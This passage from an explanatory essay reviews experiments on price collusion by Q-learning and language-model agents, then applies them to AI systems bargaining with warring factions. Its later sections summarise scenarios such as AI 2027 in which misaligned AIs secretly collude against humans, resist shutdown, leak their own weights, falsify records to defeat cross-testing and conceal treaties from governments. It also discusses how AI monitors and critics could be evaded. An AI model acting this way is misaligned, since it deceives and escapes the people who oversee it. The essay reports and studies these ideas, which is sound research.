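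Garra also repeated the regression. The DeepSeek agents responded to their rivals under both texts, but more strongly under the undercutting text (0.165) than under the profit text (0.077). GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern, so this result weakens the argument that high prices go with stronger punishments. Together, the two studies suggest that some language models tend to price high without training, but whether this tendency appears, and how strong it is, depends on the model and a few lines of text.

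How quickly prices stabilise depends much less on these details. Prices in Garra's runs had often stabilised by about round 150, whereas Q-learning agents took several hundred thousand rounds. This speed removes one strong reason to doubt that algorithms would collude in practice.

Fish and colleagues say that nobody can yet trace models' high pricing to particular training documents. They suggest that models may learn from published material on antitrust, in which case more cases and papers about collusion could make later models more prone to collude. Similarly, AI systems could learn from published discussions of AI bargaining that they can hold out together, but no experiment here tests this.

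### Dividing products between firms

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied two firms that could each sell two products, A and B. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and the price of each product fell as the total supply rose. In the main setting, firm 1's unit costs were 40 for A and 50 for B, and firm 2's were the reverse.

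The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity supplied. If both firms compete in both products, each sells about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each sells only the product it makes more cheaply, at the monopoly quantity of 60, each earns 1,800. A firm that re-enters its rival's market for one round can sell 20 units there and earn an extra 200. Under grim-trigger strategies, the threat of a return to competition deters re-entry if the discount factor is at least 200 / (2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36, which is close to the 0.39 of the standard pricing market.

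Lin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. Each run lasted 50 rounds, though the agents did not know this. They could not communicate, but they saw the last 15 rounds and kept notes as in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Many of the models divided the products between the firms. In a run with GPT-4.1 that the researchers present as representative, each product ended up with a single seller, and consumers' gain from trade was about 27 percent lower than under competition, compared with a third lower under full monopoly. Models also divided the products when the cost difference was only 1, which gave the firms almost no natural reason to specialise.

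Dividing products between firms does not always harm buyers. A firm that is the only seller of a product might still supply a lot of it, and costs fall when each firm specialises in what it can make cheaply. Lin and colleagues report that many of the models divided the markets, but only a few restricted production at consumers' expense.

The agents never re-entered a market they had left, even though re-entry would have been profitable for one round. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation, but the agents may instead have kept doing what had worked so far.

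AI systems that bargain with factions could divide the work in a similar way. Each system could serve one faction, or do one kind of work, and make no offers elsewhere, without the systems having to agree on any terms. Each faction would then have a single supplier for what it needed. This is an inference from a market with two firms and two products, but it suggests that checking only whether systems offer similar terms could miss some forms of collusion.

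### Instructions optimised for profit

A person wrote the instructions in all these experiments. Developers increasingly use software to write prompts and improve them by trial and error. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested what happens when the prompts are optimized for profit. Two agents sold in a set of simulated markets under shared instructions, which were initially blank. Another language model then read the full records and rewrote the instructions, and the agents played again. The rewriting model could give only general strategic advice and was forbidden to use the instructions to pass secrets.

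The agents already charged supracompetitive prices before optimisation, but those prices were unstable. After three revisions of their instructions, prices were more stable, the agents split profits more evenly, and each agent's profit was closer to its own monopoly level. Total profit did not change significantly. The revised instructions recommended stable relative discounts and told the agents to avoid charging identical prices. The agents behaved similarly in markets that the rewriting model had not seen, though these markets resembled the ones it had seen.

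Both agents followed the same instructions, and the model that rewrote those instructions received both agents' results, like a consultant advising two competitors at once. If each firm had optimised its own instructions, the firms might have competed more, since in Fish and colleagues' mixed market the agent with the undercutting text earned more than its rival. Warring factions would presumably not share instructions, so this finding applies to them mainly if their systems come from one developer and have common guidance built in.

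### Bans, warnings and enforced rules

In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 about collusion, and it replied that it would not help sellers collude because this is illegal and unethical. Yet agents built on GPT-4 had already charged near-monopoly prices in their experiment. Sellers could therefore adopt such agents in good faith, ask about collusion, receive this assurance and still end up with prices above the competitive level.

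Explicitly banning collusion in the prompt does little better. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a market like Lin and colleagues' with newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran 90 sessions without restrictions, 90 with a written ban on collusion and market division in each agent's prompt, and 90 with a rule that a program enforced, mainly through fines. They counted collusion as severe when there was much more specialisation by firms, or much more dominance of products by single firms, than under competition.

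Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the sessions without restrictions and 44 percent of those with the written ban, a difference too small to be reliable. The ban appeared to reduce collusion by Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini scored worse on the researchers' collusion scale with the ban than without it. Under the enforced rule, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of sessions.

To achieve this, the program had to act in 81 of the 90 sessions and impose 427 fines, so the agents had not simply learned to comply. The fines targeted specialisation and dominance, the same features Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. Agents might have changed those features without giving up much of their power over prices. Profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800 per session, but the fines themselves may account for part of that drop.

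Garra compared three measures in the standard pricing market. The first was a sentence in the prompt warning that a regulator was monitoring the market. The second was an unexplained penalty that reduced an agent's profit when prices stayed high. The third was an extra seller that charged random prices close to the old competitive price. The table places prices, not profits, on the 0-to-1 scale, with both ends recalculated for the three-seller market.

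| Measure | Price position, profit text | Price position, undercutting text | Runs above the competitive price, profit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty on profits | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Additional seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

These results are exploratory, as Garra acknowledges, because they come from a single model with only seven runs per condition. The warning seems to have worked somewhat better than the written ban did in the quantity-setting market, but most runs under the profit text still ended above the competitive price. The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, although the agents' plans did not clearly show that they had noticed it. In both studies, changing the agents' payoffs worked better than changing the text they were given.

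A ban in these markets conflicts with another instruction in the same prompt, to maximise profit. In the faction case it would conflict with the AI's own aims, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more effective there. Fines would require someone able to penalise the AIs, which may be difficult for a faction that depends on their help. A newcomer does not need that power. In Garra's market, prices fell below the competitive level even though the additional seller did not respond to the others or try to undercut them. One capable system that stayed outside a common front of AIs and offered help on ordinary terms might similarly undermine it.

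## The objection that high prices come from poor learning

Under Harrington's strict definition, high prices count as collusion only if the other sellers would punish a price cut. Sceptics think many high prices have another cause, often that the agents learned poorly and never found out that a lower price would earn them more.

In an early example, *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) present Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusive behaviour among firms that can neither communicate nor punish. Calvano and colleagues point out that Waltman and Kaymak's quantity-setting agents restricted output even more when they had no memory or concern for the future, so threats cannot have been keeping output low.

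### How agents can miss a profitable price cut

A Q-learning agent that has stopped exploring undercuts only if its Q-table assigns a higher value to the lower price than to the current one. Two agents can therefore stay at a high price without any threat of retaliation if both underestimate what a price cut would earn.

The agents may underestimate the profit from a price cut because they stop experimenting too soon. Early on, both price almost at random. If one tries a low price when its rival's price happens to be even lower, it earns little and lowers its estimate of what that price is worth. Later, when both charge high prices and a cut would be profitable, they rarely experiment, so the low estimate stays. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that algorithms operating batteries quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that such behaviour could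 come from imperfect exploration rather than from sophisticated algorithms, and that a regulator could correct it by intervening while the algorithms learn.

If poor learning causes high prices, more exploration should lower them, but the evidence is mixed. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude. In Calvano and colleagues' three-seller market, however, more exploration raised the profit gain Δ. One difference is that the agents in Abada and colleagues' work did not remember enough to make threats, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. Exploration may therefore lower prices that are high only because of poor learning, but help agents with a memory learn to punish.

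The learning rule also discards information, because it revises only the entry for the price charged, even if the agent could work out what other prices would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared this rule with one that revises the entries for all prices. Among agents that gave no weight to future profit, the first rule could lead to prices near the monopoly level, while the second led to competitive prices.

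In the standard market, for example, two agents that both charge 1.925 earn 0.337 each, and if they update only the entry for that price, they learn nothing about other prices. An agent that also calculates what it would have earned at 1.662 gets a figure of 0.412, so it raises the entry for 1.662 and soon undercuts its rival. The rival can make the same kind of calculation, and the cuts continue until both charge 1.473, where neither would have earned more at another price. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, reports that Asker and colleagues found much less collusion even when the algorithms were given only the information that demand falls as the price rises.

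These agents ignored the future, so threats could not have influenced them, and the high prices must have come from the updating rule. The same rule need not explain Calvano and colleagues' results, because their agents also updated their estimates only for the price they charged, yet set nearly competitive prices when they had no memory.

Identical algorithms can make a similar mistake by experimenting at the same time. If two sellers run the same program and it makes no random choices, both change their prices together, so neither ever observes what it would earn by undercutting alone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues credit this explanation to Hansen and colleagues (2021). The explanation applies to only some algorithms. Bichler and colleagues tested four common types of algorithm that learn from their own profits and do not condition on rivals' past prices. Three converged to competitive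 prices, and the fourth, UCB, kept prices high.

### Locking in a price

An agent that stops experimenting may also keep whatever price it happened to try. Suppose every entry in both agents' tables starts at zero, and both agents happen to charge 1.925 throughout experimentation. The entries for 1.925 rise because that price earns a profit, while the entries for all other prices stay at zero. When experimentation ends, each agent picks the price with the highest entry and charges 1.925 from then on.

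Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that such a lock-in has a positive probability and calculate a lower bound for it. While experimenting, their agents favour prices with higher table entries, so an early lead tends to reinforce itself. The same proof works for the competitive price, so chance decides which price the agents lock in. But the bound comes from only one case, in which every firm charges the same high price in every round of experimentation, so it shows that lock-in can happen but not that it is common. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that lead agents to play grim trigger, which is a true equilibrium if the firms are patient enough.

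In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel measured how often high prices come from collusive strategies. This is impractical with 15 possible prices, because the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits. They therefore let each seller charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price, which leaves 16 strategies per seller and 256 pairs. Three of these strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use the same one. They are always charging the competitive price, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift charges the monopoly price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round and the competitive price otherwise. If one of two sellers using it cuts its price, both charge the competitive price for one round and then return to the monopoly price.

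Agents can settle on a collusive strategy only after exploration has declined, because a threat has little value against a rival that sets prices mostly at random. In the simulations, grim trigger became an equilibrium after 6,633 rounds and win-stay, lose-shift after 12,308. Even then, agents that were still competing could discover the benefit of high prices only if both happened to try the monopoly price in the same round. The chance of this was about 2 percent at round 12,308 and below 0.01 percent by round 40,000, so the agents had limited time to find the collusive strategy.

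| Strategies at the end of 1,000 simulations | Share |
|---|---|
| Both agents play win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both agents play grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both agents always compete | 3.6% |
| Other pairs, none of them an equilibrium | about 53% |

Yet both agents charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time. Pairs with a collusive equilibrium can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, so much of the high pricing in this small market came from pairs without a working punishment scheme. Nobody knows whether the share would be similar with 15 prices.

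*Artificial Collusion* also questions the profit gain Δ as a measure of what the firms achieve. The standard price grid lies mostly above the competitive price, and agents that choose from it at random earn 0.280 per round, which works out to a Δ of about 0.50. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm earns 99.9 percent of its discounted profit in the first 165 rounds, when the agents price almost entirely at random. A firm that adopted the algorithm would therefore get nearly all its extra profit from the grid. But this does not explain the prices the agents settle on, since by then they no longer choose at random and Δ averages 0.85.

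### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices can arise without either a punishment scheme or a failure to optimise, the two causes economists usually assume. In their model, one seller first adopts a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule that in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. A second seller then enters and sets its prices without reacting to the first seller.

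Suppose the cheaper seller serves the whole market, production costs nothing and no buyer will pay more than 1. In 60 percent of rounds the entrant charges 1, and in the rest it charges 0.50. The first seller could charge 0.49 and sell in every round, for a profit of 0.49. If it charges 0.99 instead, it sells only when the entrant charges 1, but it earns 0.594 on average. A no-regret algorithm will therefore learn to charge 0.99. The entrant then sells only when it charges 0.50 and earns 0.20 per round on average, whereas both sellers would earn almost nothing under competition.

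Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue whenever the entrant does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, so prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price. The fraction they prove is small, but their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least about 74 percent of the monopoly price. They also find pairs of algorithms that produce high prices and that neither seller would gain by switching away from. But the result depends on the entrant following a fixed plan. When both sellers use common no-regret algorithms and the seller with the lower price serves all buyers, prices fall to the competitive level.

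The entrant in the example has a good reason not to charge 0.50 every time, because the first seller would learn to charge 0.49 and take all the customers. An ordinary learning rule can thus discourage undercutting even if nobody designed it to punish anyone. This weakens the sceptics' case in one respect, because high prices may then be stable.

Conjeaud reaches a related conclusion about exploration, finding that collusion can persist even when firms choose the exploration rate themselves. In his model, two owners each choose the rate for a Q-learning agent that has no memory, knowing how well the agents will do in the long run. He proves that in every equilibrium both owners earn more than they would under competition. An agent that does not explore makes cooperation possible but settles on the competitive price if a rival tries to exploit it. In simulations, an agent that explored more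 could take advantage of a slower rival, so owners chose more exploration than was good for their joint profit, which reduced collusion but did not end it.

Owners might also replace the algorithm. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, simulated more sophisticated algorithms and found that some exploited algorithms that only seemed to collude. They infer that progress in algorithms could in some situations reduce the problem. High prices that persist when owners tune a simple algorithm may still fall when a better one enters the market.

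### What a forced price cut can prove

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that poor learning can raise prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), they observe that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible. They call this spurious collusion and distinguish it from genuine collusion, in which the agents have learned collusive strategies. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues classify the results of their 2020 experiment as genuine collusion because the agents responded to forced price cuts and because prices depended on how much the agents valued the future. The equilibrium tests also suggest genuine collusion, since Δ was just as high in the sessions where each agent was playing a best response to the other.

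Forcing only one seller to cut its price can be misleading, though. *Artificial Collusion* gives an example with two prices. Sellers A and B both charge the monopoly price, except in the round after A alone has cut, when both charge the competitive price. If a researcher forces A to cut, prices fall for a round and then recover, and A loses money, which looks like punishment. But A doesn't respond when B cuts, so B could undercut in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.337.

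Such pairs probably do not explain most of Calvano and colleagues' sessions. If they were common, the agent forced to cut its price would often have been the one that could do so without being punished, but forced cuts lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. The example does show that researchers should force cuts on both sellers and test more than one kind of cut.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did much of this. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut lost money in 92 percent of them. It raised profit by 0.035 in that round but reduced discounted profit afterwards by 0.208. These results support Calvano and colleagues.

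Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other agent lowered its price in response, to about 1.51 on average, much as it did after a price cut. A cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more. They concede that a punishment scheme may in theory respond to any departure from the usual price, so this result is odd but not decisive.

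They also argue that the return to high prices after a cut is not evidence of a scheme. In 914 pairs, the agents ended up at the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 possible starting points, so they would have returned there after any disturbance. But agents whose scheme was to punish a cut briefly and then forgive it would do the same. The recovery is therefore compatible with both interpretations, and the losses along the way matter more.

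A more serious problem for the collusive reading is that the agents could have gained by deviating in other ways. Since each agent's final strategy is a fixed table, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the most profitable plan against it, including plans that change price many times. On average, that plan earned 17.5 percent more than the strategy the other agent had learned. Both agents were playing a best response in only one of 1,024 pairs. The punishments thus deter a single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy, but not a seller that can plan around them.

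This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their sessions ended in mutual best responses and that the average loss was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test looked only for gains from changing one price at a time. If they have misread that test, the two results conflict. They also trained their agents differently, stopping after two million rounds whether or not the agents had settled. When they trained five pairs until the strategies were stable, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent, though five pairs is a small sample.

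The evidence supports the objection only in part. The memory and discounting experiments suggest that high prices depend on how the agents respond to price cuts, but those responses have gaps that a cleverer seller could exploit. The calculation assumes that the exploited agent never learns from its losses, so a real rival might eventually close some of those gaps.

### Enforced and unenforced prices among language models

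In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran a forced-cut test on language-model agents, which Fish and colleagues' regression did not include. They copy a market mid-run, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and let both versions continue with the same random draws. Any lasting difference in the rival's prices should come from the cut, apart from some noise in how the models run. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next round has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

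Matching a rival's price cut does not prove enforcement. A seller that cares only about this round's profit also lowers its price, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. Tran and Yu therefore call a high price enforced only if a seller responds to a rival's cut more strongly than that and the cut is unprofitable for the rival. This baseline also weakens the evidence from the regression. An agent built on the open model gpt-oss-20b and told to care only about the current round had no reason to punish, but its price was still positively linked (0.21) to its rival's last price.

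Tran and Yu also changed the currency unit, multiplying all amounts of money by ten. This should not affect where prices fall between the competitive and monopoly levels, but it did for six of seven agents without special training. Those agents' prices depended on the size of the numbers in the prompt, so at least part of what looked like collusion came from a crude rule of thumb.

The researchers used two markets, the standard pricing market and a trading market. In the trading market, two traders know what an asset is worth, but large orders move the price against them, so both earn more if both trade less. When they compete, each orders 0.71 units per unit of value. If they colluded as a cartel, each would order 0.53 and earn an eighth more.

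Q-learning can produce a price that the agents enforce in one market and one that they do not enforce in another. In the pricing market, the agents lowered their prices by 1.3 times the size of a rival's cut, and the cut lost money. In the trading market, they closed 86 percent of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, but none reacted when one of them traded more aggressively, and that agent gained. Agents that ignored the future held back even more, as Waltman and Kaymak's did. Random price movements had sometimes made large orders look bad, and the agents had permanently stopped placing them.

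### What training teaches a language model

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the choices that earned it the most. Their main model, Qwen3-0.6B, at first charged far more than the monopoly price and ignored its rival. They trained separate versions of it against different opponents. One opponent was a copy of the model, and another played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last price. A third, the cheater, undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half the rounds, unless the model deterred it with a price war. After training, they paired each version with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind.

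| Trained against | Price position (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Profit gain Δ | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Does a cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| The cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

The versions trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater both charged twice their cost and earned nearly identical profits, so an observer could not tell them apart by their prices. But the version trained against tit-for-tat had learned only to avoid provoking retaliation. When it played a copy of itself, neither retaliated, so an agent that cut its price by 10 percent gained 0.39 of a round's competitive profit. The version trained against the cheater had learned to match price cuts, so the same cut lost 0.18.

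Even this enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and in two of the others the agents undercut each other into a price war. Where agents did match cuts, a cut of 5 percent or less was still profitable, because their prices were above the monopoly level and a small cut by both raised profit.

The models never learned to start the price war that would have stopped the cheater, although doing so would have been profitable. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already tries, and in each run the model tried a price war 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. Matching the rival's price was easier to find because the rival's last price appeared in the prompt. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned to respond with a price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced the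 language model to start a price war in a tenth of its responses, it learned to do so in all four runs. In three of them, though, it started price wars only in situations similar to those it had practised in.

Nine language-model agents set prices without such training or any instruction to punish, and only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. When the rival cut its price by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 cut its own by almost exactly as much (1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut), but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated, so a model's stated plans are poor evidence of what it would do if a rival cut its price.

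These findings come mostly from small models and a few training runs, and the test would not detect an agent that punishes only repeated price cuts. Larger models might learn more from the same training. Still, the experiment distinguishes an agent that keeps its price high because it expects punishment from one that would punish others, though the two look alike from outside.

### A common front that nobody enforces

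The same distinction applies to AI systems that bargain with warring factions, though this is an inference from these markets. Suppose every system on both sides asks for generous terms. They may do so because each would respond to a lower offer from another, because each merely expects the others to respond, or because they all follow a similar habit. A faction that sees only the terms cannot tell which explanation is true.

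If no other system would respond to a lower offer, a capable system is more likely than a Q-learning agent to notice that it could gain by making one, because it can estimate what an offer would bring without trying it. Capable systems may also be better at retaliating. Matching any lower offer would remove much of the gain from making one, and GPT-5.2 matched price cuts without being told to. But a record of high terms is weak evidence that the systems would respond this way, so it gives no assurance that they would keep terms high once one of them saw an advantage in undercutting the others.

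## Two views of how rival AIs would bargain with warring factions

People who study the risks of advanced AI have long argued over whether rival systems would side with each other against humans. Some expect AIs on opposing sides to make deals that benefit both AIs at the humans' expense. Others think such a deal would be hard to make and harder to keep, or that humans could prevent it. Most of this debate has not drawn on the pricing experiments.

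### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about how AI might develop over a few years. Two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, race against each other. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-5, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. It secretly works to make the world safe for Agent-4, the AI that designed it.

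In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese system, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in that position. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, but its goals are somewhat different, so the two are not natural allies. They still agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

Each AI then persuades its own side that the enemy is building terrifying weapons. Both countries put AIs in charge of new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race. The AIs propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them both, and they design it together. The public believes Consensus-1 wants both nations to flourish, but it has inherited the goals of the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

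On this view, two powerful AIs with different goals would rather share than fight, and neither government could tell whether a peace was an agreement between the nations or a deal between the AIs.

This differs from holding out, because neither AI refuses to help or asks for better terms. Each gives its side a great deal of help and benefits from the factories, weapons and trust it receives in return. Customers in the pricing experiments can at least see that the price is high, but a government in *AI 2027* that compared the two AIs' terms would find nothing wrong with either.

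### A three-way split

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions of the earlier story. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In China, the copy meets Deep-1, which DeepCent built from an OpenBrain model stolen earlier. Each AI would like to cooperate for as long as that benefits it and then seize power alone. To prevent this, they merge their operations. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work throughout DeepCent, and neither AI can take over without the other.

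The story then describes something close to an AI bargaining with warring factions. Agent-4 publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It writes to leaders in several dozen countries, offers to help them catch up with the United States, and assures them they can switch it off at any time. The United States threatens sanctions and makes a rival offer. Countries that accept inspections of their data centres can share 15 percent of America's AI computing power and use Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to its makers. More than a dozen countries choose Agent-4 anyway.

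Here the AIs compete to offer their help, and Agent-4 openly asks for very little. In return, it really gets control over its hosts' weapons. The hosts hand over some of them, and Agent-4 takes others by hacking.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 (formerly Deep-1) put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent. They contact Elara-3 and threaten a war that they would probably lose. The three AIs agree to divide the universe beyond Earth, with 50 percent going to Deep-2, 25 percent to Agent-4, and 25 percent to Elara-3, which holds its share for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three-quarters despite being the weaker side because Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything.

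Elara-3 reports the whole deal to the White House. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the arms-control treaty that goes with it. A loyal AI can therefore join a bargain in which humanity loses most of its future, because the alternative looks worse.

The AI Futures Project does not assume that these AIs trust each other, so the treaty at first depends on physical measures, such as shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. It takes most of a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, which then enforces the deal much as a government enforces the law between neighbours. This replaces the reward-punishment scheme of the pricing markets, because the AIs do not have to keep punishing each other if a stronger system can stop any of them from breaking the agreement.

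Neither scenario is evidence that AIs would behave this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their work guesswork. The later scenario isn't an independent check, because its author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and does not know whether the similar endings come from a lack of imagination or something real. The author also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, and wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

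### Whether the AIs could carry out a deal

In an online response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen accepts that Agent-5 and the Chinese AI might both gain from a deal but doubts that they could carry it out. The weaker AI could not check what the stronger one was building into their joint successor. Like a used-car buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one, it would demand more to make up for the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give.

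The AIs would also have to solve the alignment problem themselves, since they would need to give their successor exactly the goals they had agreed on. Gatlen thinks a model's values are bound up with its whole structure and hard to extract. He estimates about a 90 percent chance that copying Agent-5's values accurately would take more than a year. Meanwhile, human overseers might become suspicious, or someone else might build a stronger system.

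He then considers a simpler deal, a lottery in which the loser is deleted:

| Outcome | If the AIs fight | If they hold the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| The Chinese AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

Both AIs double their chances. They want the same prize, but their interests are not completely opposed, because fighting could destroy them both. However, the loser would have a strong reason to back out, and no stronger party exists to delete it if it did. Gatlen concludes that problems of trust and enforcement may make any form of cooperation too difficult. He acknowledges that his probabilities are intuitions and that his knowledge of verifiable contracts is limited.

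The later scenario addresses some of these doubts by replacing trust with inspections and special chips. Building a successor with the right goals is still difficult, and even in the story the AIs are not entirely sure they have succeeded.

Gatlen's objections apply less to holding out, though this is an inference. AIs that only demand a lot for their help do not have to merge their values or build anything together. They need to know what the others are demanding and be ready to match a lower offer, as GPT-5.2 matched price cuts. The factions could therefore face steep demands even if Gatlen is right that AIs would fail to agree on a successor.

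### Designing systems that do not collude

Drexler (2025) argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that humans can prevent collusion by the way they organise AI systems, an argument he also made in his earlier technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He disputes the belief that highly capable systems would inevitably collude, which leads people to dismiss using some AIs to check others.

In his proposal, several AI systems compete to suggest plans, and others compete to find faults in those plans. Humans choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work. A deceptive plan succeeds only if every critic that could expose it stays silent.

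Drexler lists six conditions that affect collusion. The last column of the table applies them to the faction case and is an inference.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Faction case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Probably few that are capable enough to matter |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails | A faction needs only one capable system to break ranks |
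| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Depends on whether the systems have a common origin |
| Communication | Free | Restricted | Each faction controls only its own side |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, hard to observe | Repeated, but factions may keep terms secret |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared | Uncertain |

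Some results from the pricing experiments fit the list. In Calvano and colleagues' market, collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew and almost disappeared when the agents had no memory. Drexler similarly recommends fixed models that keep no record of earlier problems.

His argument is about what designers can achieve when they control the whole arrangement, including the information each system receives. Warring factions don't have that control, because each can restrict its own AIs but cannot restrict the enemy's or add independent critics on the other side. War also gives both factions a reason to remove safeguards that slow them down. In *AI 2027*, American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop because Agent-5 has convinced them that China is building terrifying new weapons.

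On the other hand, enemies have a reason to expose each other's AIs. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other, although both are American at that point. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but China is already running a copy.

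The usual reply to Drexler is that people should not expect to outwit systems much more intelligent than they are. If twenty such systems would each do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they will probably find a way to cooperate. Each might predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. Humans could not join on equal terms, because they cannot predict the AIs nearly as well. Copies of a single model might not need to communicate to cooperate.

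This reply gives a reason to distrust any particular safeguard, but it doesn't show that every AI would join the same coalition. Systems with different goals will eventually compete for the same resources, and any alliance between them may last only until one of them can win alone. A system that partly shares human goals might also prefer humans as partners. Drexler's argument requires only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so his opponents have to show that none would. But the war will determine which arrangement the warring factions get. Even some people who accept Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups of AIs expect two unconstrained superintelligent systems to collude, and the situation in *AI 2027* is closer to that second case.

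### Mixed camps of humans and AIs

A future war might set some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs, rather than humans against AIs, because AIs could have different values from one another, as people do. In that case it would make little sense to ask whether "the AIs" are aligned with "us". If a system escaped from an American company and joined North Korea, Americans would call it misaligned, but North Koreans might not.

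People who are more worried about misalignment agree that mixed camps are likely. Rogue AIs would look for human allies, and opposing human groups would use AI. But an AI in one of these camps may have goals of its own and not care which side wins, even if it has never rebelled. The secret agreement in *AI 2027* starts from this position, with each government trusting its own AI.

We therefore can't tell from mixed camps alone whether AIs would compete. If each AI wants its own faction to win, it gains little from an agreement with the enemy's AI beyond avoiding a ruinous war. If neither cares who wins, both can gain by bypassing the humans and bargaining with each other.

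Human factions could also form a cartel. If they all refused to work with AIs except on agreed terms, the AIs would have no one else to turn to. But warring factions would struggle to keep such a pact, because each would fear that another was about to make its own deal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States tries something similar against Agent-4 and fails because other countries fear American dominance more than they fear Agent-4. Hostility between factions therefore weakens the humans' bargaining position, whatever its effect on the AIs' position.

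### Paying an AI to break ranks

A faction facing a common front of AIs could offer one of them a reward for leaving it. Competition authorities do something similar when they waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. The reward would have to make up for what the AI loses when the others retaliate.

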